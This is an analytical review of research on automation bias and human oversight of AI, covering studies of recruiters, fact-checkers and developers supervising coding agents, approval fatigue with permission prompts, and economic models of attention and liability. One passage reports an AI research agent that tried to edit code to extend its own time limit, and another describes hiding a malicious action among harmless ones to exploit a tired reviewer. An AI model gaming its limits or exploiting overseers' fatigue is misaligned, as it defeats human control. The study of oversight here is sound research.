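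Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The published abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students would have been better off without the aid only if a mistake on those events was at least 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the others.

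The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Skitka therefore used written scenarios to find out whether people fail to check other instruments or check them and then discount what they see. Seventy students imagined they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. They read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. On average they had no preference for the computer, and they mostly went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges.

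This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People were told how reliable each source was, which spared them part of the judgment, and they did not have to steer while reading the scenario. In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, people leaned towards action when one source recommended it and the other recommended none, whichever source it came from. The aid in the simulator always recommended action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some of the errors of commission may therefore come from a preference for acting rather than from special deference to a computer.

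Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students in the same simulator. Three of them reduced neither kind of error: a second crew member, an instruction that students must verify the aid's output, and the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining both kinds of error to students beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias is therefore right if "prevent" means eliminate, but training can reduce errors of commission.

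### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the simulator, people used a joystick and had only seconds to respond. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied people who could work at their own pace. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each section of an application stayed hidden until the recruiter clicked on it, and the software recorded the clicks and the time spent.

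Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Each recruiter judged four applications without AI and then eight with whatever help their group received, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

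Recruiters also read a description of their AI. Those with the 85% version read that it had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected, and that it had made "a few mistakes" on close calls. They also read that the "vast majority" of its recommendations, about 85%, had been correct. The 75% version used "well", "pleased", "some mistakes" and "large majority" instead, and gave the figure as about 75%. The third version described the AI's recommendations as "almost always correct".

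For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

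Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the worse AI slowed people down than to say, as Dell'Acqua does, that the better AI put them to sleep. The number of clicks did not clearly differ, so recruiters with the worse AI seem to have spent the extra time thinking about much the same information.

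The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The worse AI's advantage was one percentage point, and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point disadvantage to a four-point advantage. Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence into a ten-point scale, on which the worse AI was ahead by 0.2 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. He writes in the abstract that recruiters with the worse AI improved as they learned to work with it. But over the 32 main applications, their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second.

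The worse AI mainly helped recruiters who considered themselves experienced, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the others. The near-perfect AI helped them less than it helped the others, raising their accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8. People who trust their own judgment more will sometimes override a system that is right. But these subgroups were small, and the differences between them may not replicate.

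Recruiters reportedly followed the 85% accurate AI about 74% of the time and the 75% accurate AI about 53% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the recruiters' accuracy in the table. Each decision had only two possible answers, so to reach that accuracy, recruiters with the 75% accurate AI would have had to override about 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its correct ones. People who were right only 72% of the time without help are unlikely to have spotted errors that well. The measure of following may therefore not mean simple agreement, and it is poor evidence of how carefully recruiters checked the recommendations.

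### Whether the recruiters helped at all

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. They were right 74% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did about as well as it would have done alone. Collins concluded that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

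His arithmetic is sound, and it shows that recruiters also rejected correct recommendations. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI got 25.6% of their decisions wrong. If they had accepted every recommendation, including all the AI's mistakes, they would have been wrong only 15% of the time. So they must have rejected a correct recommendation in at least 10.6% of decisions.

Dell'Acqua estimated that following the better AI more often made recruiters less accurate. But the estimate is imprecise, and Dell'Acqua attributed the whole difference in accuracy between two groups of recruiters to how often they followed their AI, although one group's AI was more accurate than the other's. Recruiters who followed the better AI every time would have been 85% accurate.

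Collins's conclusion depends on knowing how accurate the AI is and on all errors being equally bad. A firm that has just bought a screening system may not know whether it is 85% accurate on its own applicants, and needs people to check. A reviewer may also have information about a case that the system lacks. But neither point supports the claim that a firm may do better with a worse AI, because in this experiment both groups of recruiters did worse than the better AI would have done alone.

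Collins also objected that the two descriptions differed in several phrases as well as the percentage, so nobody can tell which difference made recruiters spend more time. He suspects that the percentages had no effect. Recruiters probably learned little from their own experience, because in eight practice applications the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the worse one 2. The descriptions therefore probably caused much of the difference in time spent. This matters little if the question is whether people check less when they believe a system is good, but it matters more to a firm choosing between systems, which could buy the better AI and describe it more modestly.

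Collins doubted that the accuracy result would replicate but was more optimistic about the result on time and effort. That seems right. The experiment is good evidence that people spend longer on each case when they think an AI is less reliable, but it does not establish that they then make better decisions. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and does not mention how uncertain the accuracy result is.

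### Fact-checkers who saw how sure the AI was

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured effort in a much larger experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. An AI gave them the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities were well calibrated, so about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. The software recorded how long participants took and whether they clicked on a search link, and participants reported whether they had used an outside source.

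In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave a probability of 50%. In the second stage, about 2,000 people judged some statements with the AI's help and others without it. The AI's predictions reduced people's effort, as the average time fell from 48 to 45 seconds and the share of statements for which they clicked the search link fell from 42% to 37%.

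Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, even though people put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the reduced effort made people's own information, apart from what the AI told them, only 0.1 percentage points less likely on average to point to the right answer. The estimated loss was 2.7 points for statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. Less checking does not by itself prove neglect, because spending less effort can be sensible when the AI is confident and a search is less likely to change the answer. The same is true of a supervisor who looks less often at a dependable machine.

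The fact-checkers had the same trouble as the recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who could see its predictions. People improved on the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right when it put the probability at 50%. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

Participants trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The team estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's prediction its proper weight would add only 0.1.

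Professional radiologists seem to make a different mistake. Agarwal and colleagues studied them in 2023 using a model in which a person who combines two independent sources perfectly gives each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's prediction only 0.26. The fact-checkers gave their own information 1.6 and the AI 0.8. Both groups relied too little on the AI relative to their own judgment, the radiologists because they discounted the AI and the fact-checkers because they overrated themselves.

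The second stage also tested whether giving people less information would improve their decisions by making them work harder. For some statements, people saw one of three possible probabilities instead of the exact one. Their accuracy was 72.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 72.3% they achieved with the exact probability. They were less accurate when they were told nothing about individual statements. These results are evidence against a general rule that vaguer or worse AI leads to better decisions, though Agarwal and colleagues allow that it could where people's effort responds more strongly.

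The best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues found let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. This arrangement was 74.9% accurate. The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. They also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, with web access. On its own, it got 86.4% of the statements right. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision with its help, and reach 86.7% if people decided only the 14% of cases best left to them. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's.

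How much effort people put into checking also depends on how much work a check takes. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, some with an AI assistant that gave them deceptive help. With short videos, those given deceptive help took 1.5% longer than people without an assistant, which suggests that some grew suspicious and checked. With long videos, they finished 24% faster than the unassisted group. They may have checked less because checking a long video takes more work, but total time does not show what anyone checked.

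### Three causes of a wrong acceptance

Suppose an AI recommends a weak candidate and the recruiter invites her for an interview. The recruiter may not have looked at the application, may have looked at it and misjudged the candidate, or may have judged the candidate correctly and deferred to the AI anyway. Only the first is straightforwardly a lack of attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) make a similar point about the word "over-reliance", which they think hides several mechanisms, not all of which training and new procedures address.

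A simple formula shows how the causes combine. Let *l* be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer looks into, *j* the share of those that she judges correctly, and *r* the share of her correct judgments that she abandons in favour of the AI. The share of wrong recommendations that she overrides is

d = l × j × (1 − r).

Suppose a reviewer looks into 80% of an AI system's wrong recommendations, judges 80% of those correctly, and still defers to the system on 20% of the ones she judged correctly. She catches 51% of the errors, and would catch only 64% if she looked into every case. Another reviewer might also catch 51% because he looks into about half the cases and makes no mistakes on those. Paying him to check more could almost double the number he catches. Someone using a model that attributes every missed error to low attention would recommend the same remedy for both reviewers.

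Deferring to an AI system is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a recruiter is right 72% of the time, her AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. If she has no other reason to doubt the AI's answer, she should defer, even though she will sometimes give up a correct answer.

Researchers can't separate these causes just by asking people what they did, because someone who never looked may sincerely report that she looked and saw nothing wrong. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

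A better method is to hide the evidence behind a button, plant known errors among the recommendations, and record which evidence people open. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used look-up records this way. Reviewers who believed that few drafts were wrong looked up fewer figures. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer never opened the relevant line, and in all 20 reviews where the reviewer opened it, the error was corrected. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the results may not apply to people, but the same method could be used with them. It works best when time is also recorded, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters clicked about as often with either imperfect AI but spent very different amounts of time on each application.

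Researchers can isolate deference by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people each completed 160 rounds and reported their beliefs before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) also recorded workers' first choices and final answers. Someone who changes a correct answer to the AI's wrong one has deferred to the AI. But this method makes people form a view of every case, so it can't show how often they would normally skip that step.

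An experiment could estimate all three causes by randomly assigning people to answer before seeing the recommendation or to see it straight away, with the same planted errors in both groups. Suppose people who answer first judge 80% of the errors correctly, then change a tenth of those answers to match the AI, so they catch 72%. If people who see the recommendation straight away catch only 36%, they probably looked properly at about half the cases. This assumes that, when they do look, they judge a case as well and defer as often as the first group. Recording which evidence they opened would help to test this, because anyone who opened it and still accepted the error must have misread it, misjudged it or deferred.

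## Supervising software agents

A person who supervises a software agent gives it a goal, and the agent may then read files, change them and run dozens of commands before it returns a result. She can check its work at several points and may catch an error she missed earlier, whereas a recruiter who reviews an AI system's recommendations makes one decision about each. Nearly all the evidence on how well people do this comes from programmers, who took up agents early and whose results are easy to test.

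### Four points at which to check

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a slow web page load faster. She can check its work at four points, and her attention can lapse at each:

- The plan: the agent proposes to store copies of old search results. She may approve this without noticing that the plan never deletes the copies.
- Permission prompts: the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. After many harmless requests, she may approve one unread.
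- Running actions: she can watch the agent work and interrupt it. She may be answering email when it starts to change the wrong files.
- The final result: she can read the new code and test it. She may check only that the page now loads quickly.

A permission prompt resembles a takeover request in a car because both require the supervisor to act. But almost every takeover request means that the car needs help, while almost every permission prompt concerns a harmless command. An error in a running action produces no alert, so the supervisor will catch it only if she is watching.

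In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh explain why checking the plan and the result may not be enough. An agent can misread the goal when planning, and it can depart from the plan when carrying it out. They cite an agent that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who saw only a sensible plan and a finished experiment could easily have missed this.

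### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least once a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Many of these developers put effort into supervision before the agent started, writing standing instructions, listing things it must not delete and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it run and did most of their checking at the end, using four shortcuts. They took the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries. When they worked with unfamiliar technology, they tended to trust the agent because they could not judge its work. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not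 known a month earlier.

How carefully developers supervised agents varied with the task. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Developers seldom watched agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not hold for an agent that works for hours.

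Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked.

Both sets of interviews rely on self-report. The second also asked people to recall times when they had accepted AI output without careful evaluation, so it cannot show how common such lapses are. Some lapses will be missing, because people do not always notice them. One participant realised how little they had been checking only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

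### When wrong code passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment that did not depend on memory. They gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

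Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows what went wrong in those 43 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
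| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the tasks in the first row fit the simple explanation that the person did not look. In the other 37 tasks, an activity log would have recorded extra checking. One defect, for example, made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

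Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% applies to these defects and not to agents' errors in general. Nobody wrote the same programs by hand for comparison, so the experiment can't show automation complacency in the strict sense.

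A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of the 11 that came with one task of correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the extra care fades after a single success. But participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the extra care had simply faded, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. Either a success after a failure is unusually reassuring, or the six people who supplied those 11 results were not typical.

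### Approving commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts for many customers and published data to support the change.

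According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but it may only mean that most commands are harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans is weak evidence too, since people may reject a plan because they want something else, whether or not they have read it closely.

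In an experiment with planted errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

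Anthropic had a product to promote. The testers risked little because they were not working on their own projects, and real users may be more careful with their own files. The company doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, late commands may have gone mostly to people who clicked through prompts quickly. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the fall in refusals could come from less careful reading or from greater reluctance to refuse. Even so, a refusal rate of 17% early in a session means that most testers missed the danger before a long run of prompts could have tired them.

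### Automatic approval and interruptions

People who tire of approval prompts can let the agent approve its own actions and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's other services. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

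More automatic approval therefore does not necessarily mean less oversight. If an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, a person who reviews every prompt as well as Anthropic's testers did will stop about 14. Someone who approves everything automatically but notices 20 of the harmful actions in time to stop them will do better. However, a prompt comes before the action, while an interruption usually comes after it has started, which is too late if the agent has just deleted the only copy of a file.

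The figures do not show that experienced users oversee agents as well as beginners do. Users who review approval prompts can correct the agent by refusing one, but users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise with automatic approval even if people corrected the agent no more often. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

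Anthropic notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting a default setting to suit their preferences. To tell whether their oversight improved or declined, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group failed to stop.

### When output outruns the reviewers

Reviewers can also miss errors because they have too much to read. Unlike habit and fatigue, this problem affects people who are rested and suspicious. A team with ten hours a week for review can spend 30 minutes on each of 20 changes, but only 15 minutes on each of 40.

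*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

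The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These percentages understate how diligent the reviewers were. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly as many per reviewer as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. He et al. similarly found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

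Volume explains this pattern better than blind trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. Some reviews were also missing because the company began to let automated systems approve some changes. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

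Evidence on how closely people review agents' code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found fewer human comments per thousand lines in code from 224 organisations, both on pull requests with traces of AI use and on those without. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from human developers. More comments could mean that reviewers read agents' code more closely, or that they find more wrong with it.

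The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. The flat merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because more lenient review would also let changes through. The revert rate is better evidence, because developers should have had to undo more changes if the loss of human review had let through many obvious defects. He and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

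The revert rate can stay flat while more defects go unnoticed, because developers revert only the defects they notice. Suppose 2% of changes are defective and people notice and revert three-quarters of those. The revert rate is 1.5%, and 0.5% of changes have an unnoticed defect. If 3% are defective and people notice only half, the revert rate is still 1.5%, but the share with an unnoticed defect has tripled to 1.5%. A flat revert rate also doesn't show whether people still review carefully. If they review less, automated review may have caught the defects they missed, or the reviews they stopped doing may have caught few defects.

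### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how requests for approval can wear out the person who answers them. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action an agent proposes. It lets low-risk actions run and escalates the others to a person. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the person wrongly approves it. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

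r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. Each request beyond C lowers reliability by s = 0.02, down to a floor of r_min = 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. The table gives the results for three values of C.

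| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is therefore highest when the guard escalates fewer than all actions. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited attention by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C at 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones has a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays reliable until there are about 100 harmless actions.

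This is a simulation without human subjects. Turan chose the shape and parameters of the fatigue curve instead of measuring them, and says that the peak follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also leaves out recovery, so 60 requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 60 in a month.

The size of the effect depends on how far reliability can fall. One extra harmless request at the start pushes every later request back by one place, and over a long run the resulting small losses add up to the difference between the reviewer's starting reliability and the floor. With Turan's numbers, one harmless request could lead to up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 fewer catches if all the later requests were dangerous. Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%, so the loss would be at most about 0.12 catches. Even early in a session, they were less reliable than Turan's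 exhausted reviewer. Asking people like them less often would help much less than it does in the model, because most of their misses did not come from fatigue.

### Necessary shortcuts or failed oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the habits of the developers they interviewed "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". In their view, agents will always produce more than a person can follow, so people have to settle for good-enough supervision. Checking every step would also use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Even an ideal observer does not watch a dependable machine constantly.

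Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the same interviews as evidence that oversight is getting worse. They accept that shortcuts are practical, but expect them to lead to poor control. The user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces material faster than she can review it. They also argue that long-term use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. The laboratory study gives this claim little support, since people who often delegated work to agents fixed about as many silent defects as those who seldom did. But the study had only 36 participants and did not follow them over time.

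The two positions are closer than they sound, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers. On both accounts, users cannot check everything. The main difference is whether to judge users by what is feasible or by what safety requires. Passi and Singh add that users often lack the knowledge and control needed to step in effectively, yet still take the blame when an agent fails. On that view, a developer can behave reasonably even though her approval provides less protection than her employer assumes.

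Whether a particular shortcut is reasonable depends on how often it misleads and how much harm results. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are wrong even though they pass their tests, and reading each change carefully for half an hour would catch half of those errors. The developer would spend 50 hours reading for each error she caught. That is too much for a prototype she will throw away next week, but not for a change that could delete customers' records. To choose well, she needs a fair estimate of that error rate, but the laboratory participants who missed a silent defect were usually confident that their code was right.

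## Models in which attention falls as autonomy rises

Turan's simulated reviewer makes mistakes because an agent asks for approval too often. The economists Obidzinski and Oytana model the opposite case, in which a user has to intervene so rarely that she is not ready when she must. In their 2024 model, the user's attention falls as the machine's autonomy rises. They use the model to study how the law should divide the cost of accidents between the machine's manufacturer and its user.

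### A weight between the right action and a default

Gabaix, in *Behavioral inattention*, a 2019 survey of how economists model attention, gives the formula at the centre of their model. Let x be the right action in a given situation and x_d the default, which is what the person would do without thinking, typically the average of the right actions. A person with attention m chooses

mx + (1 − m)x_d.

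Suppose a driver usually has to move over 1 metre to pass an obstacle, but this obstacle requires 2 metres. With full attention (m = 1) she moves over 2 metres, and with none (m = 0) she moves over 1. If m is 0.6, she moves over 1.6 metres and may clip the obstacle.

One justification for the formula is that people see the world through noise. If the right action varies with variance σ²ₓ and the person's impression of it contains an error with variance σ²ₑ, the best she can do is to trust the impression only in part. On average she then follows the formula, with

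m = σ²ₓ / (σ²ₓ + σ²ₑ).

If the noise varies as much as the right action does, m is 0.5. Someone who acts on the default can therefore be responding sensibly to poor information.

### How economists have estimated m

Most estimates of m come from shopping and finance. A shopper who pays a price p and then a tax τ at the till may behave as if the total were p + mτ. Researchers estimate m by dividing shoppers' response to the tax by their response to an equal rise in the price on the label. If a 10% rise in the label price cuts sales by 20% and a 10% tax at the till cuts them by 7%, m is 0.35.

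Gabaix collected eleven such estimates, which range from 0 to 0.82 with a mean of 0.44:

| What people had to notice | Estimated m |
|---|---|
| Shipping costs for CDs on eBay (two estimates) | 0.82 and 0.55 |
| Future fuel costs when buying a car | 0.76 |
| The later digits of a used car's mileage | 0.69 |
| News in company earnings announcements | 0.54 |
| The same news when it came out on a Friday | 0.41 |
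| Sales tax in an experiment, at three times the normal rate | 0.48 |
| Sales tax in the same experiment, at the normal rate | 0.25 |
| Sales tax on groceries | 0.35 |
| Sales tax on beer | 0.06 |
| Shipping costs for iPods on eBay | 0.00 |

People mostly paid more attention when more money was at stake. The sales-tax experiment also showed that attention varied greatly from person to person. In *Estimating Behavioral Inattention*, Benchimol, Bounader and Dotta (2025) estimated a related parameter for whole economies, which measures how much people discount the future when they form expectations. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 across 22 countries.

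These estimates do not give a value of m for someone supervising a machine. The mean of 0.44 describes people who overlooked part of a price, and a driver has much stronger reasons to notice a lorry. The method still applies, since it measures attention by its effect on what people do. Gabaix calls this "effective attention" and separates it from "observable attention", such as the time a person spends looking. The two can differ, as when a bored student watches an entire lecture and learns almost nothing.

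### When more autonomy reduces harm

In the model of Obidzinski and Oytana, the user has to step in for a share 1 − π of situations, which costs her an effort k each time. She knows that she is needed, but she chooses her action by Gabaix's formula and may therefore choose badly. Let H(m) be the average harm per intervention, which is zero at full attention and rises as attention falls. The machine itself never causes harm. Expected harm is then

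(1 − π)H(m(π)).

More autonomy has two effects on this product. The user steps in less often, but her attention m(π) is lower when she does, so each intervention does more harm. Differentiating with respect to π gives −H + (1 − π)(dH/dπ), which is negative when

(1 − π)(dH/dπ)/H < 1.

The left-hand side is roughly the percentage by which harm per intervention rises when interventions become 1% rarer. If it is below 1, more autonomy makes the user safer. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that this condition holds but accept that it may not when the user's choice is complex.

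It is a strong assumption. Suppose harm is half the squared distance between the user's action and the right one, a form they give as an example. The user misses the right action by (1 − m) times its distance from the default, so if the right action has a variance of 1,

H(m) = ½(1 − m)².

Suppose also, for illustration, that m = 0.9 − 0.6π, so attention falls from 0.9 without the machine towards 0.3 as autonomy approaches 1.

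| Autonomy (π) | Attention (m) | Harm per intervention | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.205 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.241 | 0.002 |

Expected harm rises until π reaches 0.61, where it is more than eight times as high as without the machine. It then falls, but stays above the manual level until the machine handles about 98% of situations. A manufacturer that improved its product from 25% to 60% autonomy would therefore make its customers less safe.

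If harm is quadratic and attention falls linearly, the condition holds at every level of autonomy only if attention falls by no more than half the user's initial inattention in total. For a user whose attention starts at 0.9, initial inattention is 0.1, so attention can fall no lower than 0.85. The condition is therefore hardest to satisfy for people who do the job well by hand, such as trained pilots, because they cause so little harm to begin with.

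A less demanding test is whether a particular machine is safer than having no machine. A machine that handles 90% of situations passes if harm per intervention rises less than tenfold. In the example, it rises 41-fold.

Obidzinski and Oytana also give a numerical example with three levels of autonomy, but the example does not satisfy their own condition. Each intervention costs the user 40, and the social cost is the sum of development costs, intervention costs and expected harm.

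| Autonomy | Chance that the user must intervene | Harm per intervention | Expected harm | Development cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 25 | 39 |

Expected harm rises from 10 to 12 before it falls to 6, much as in the quadratic example. The low-autonomy machine is still worth having because it saves 16 in intervention costs, far more than the extra harm and development cost combined. A machine can therefore benefit society overall even if it causes more accidents.

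### Who should pay for the harm

The law can make the user pay a share α of the harm and the manufacturer the rest. In the model, a single manufacturer chooses the machine's autonomy and its price, and each user then decides whether to buy.

Naive users believe they are fully attentive, so they expect to do no harm with or without the machine. They value it only because it saves them effort, and will pay up to πk. Sophisticated users know their limits and will pay up to

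πk + H(m(0)) − α(1 − π)H(m(π)).

The second term is the harm they would do without the machine, and the third is their share of the harm they will do with it. If the safety condition holds, the second term is larger than the third, so sophisticated users will pay more than naive ones. The manufacturer can charge either a low price that everyone will pay or a high one that only sophisticated users will pay.

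Society does best when everyone has the machine and the manufacturer raises autonomy until one more step would cost as much as it saves in effort and harm (Proposition 1). At the low price, the manufacturer stops short of this point unless it is liable for all the harm. Naive users will not pay extra for a safer machine, so the manufacturer's only reason to reduce harm is the share of damages it must pay. It invests more in autonomy when that share is larger.

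At the high price, liability does not affect the level of autonomy the manufacturer chooses. If the manufacturer shifts some of the harm onto sophisticated users, they reduce what they are willing to pay by the same amount. The manufacturer therefore bears the full cost either way, and chooses the right level of autonomy for the people who buy (Proposition 2). But naive users don't buy the machine, and society bears the harm and effort that it would have saved them.

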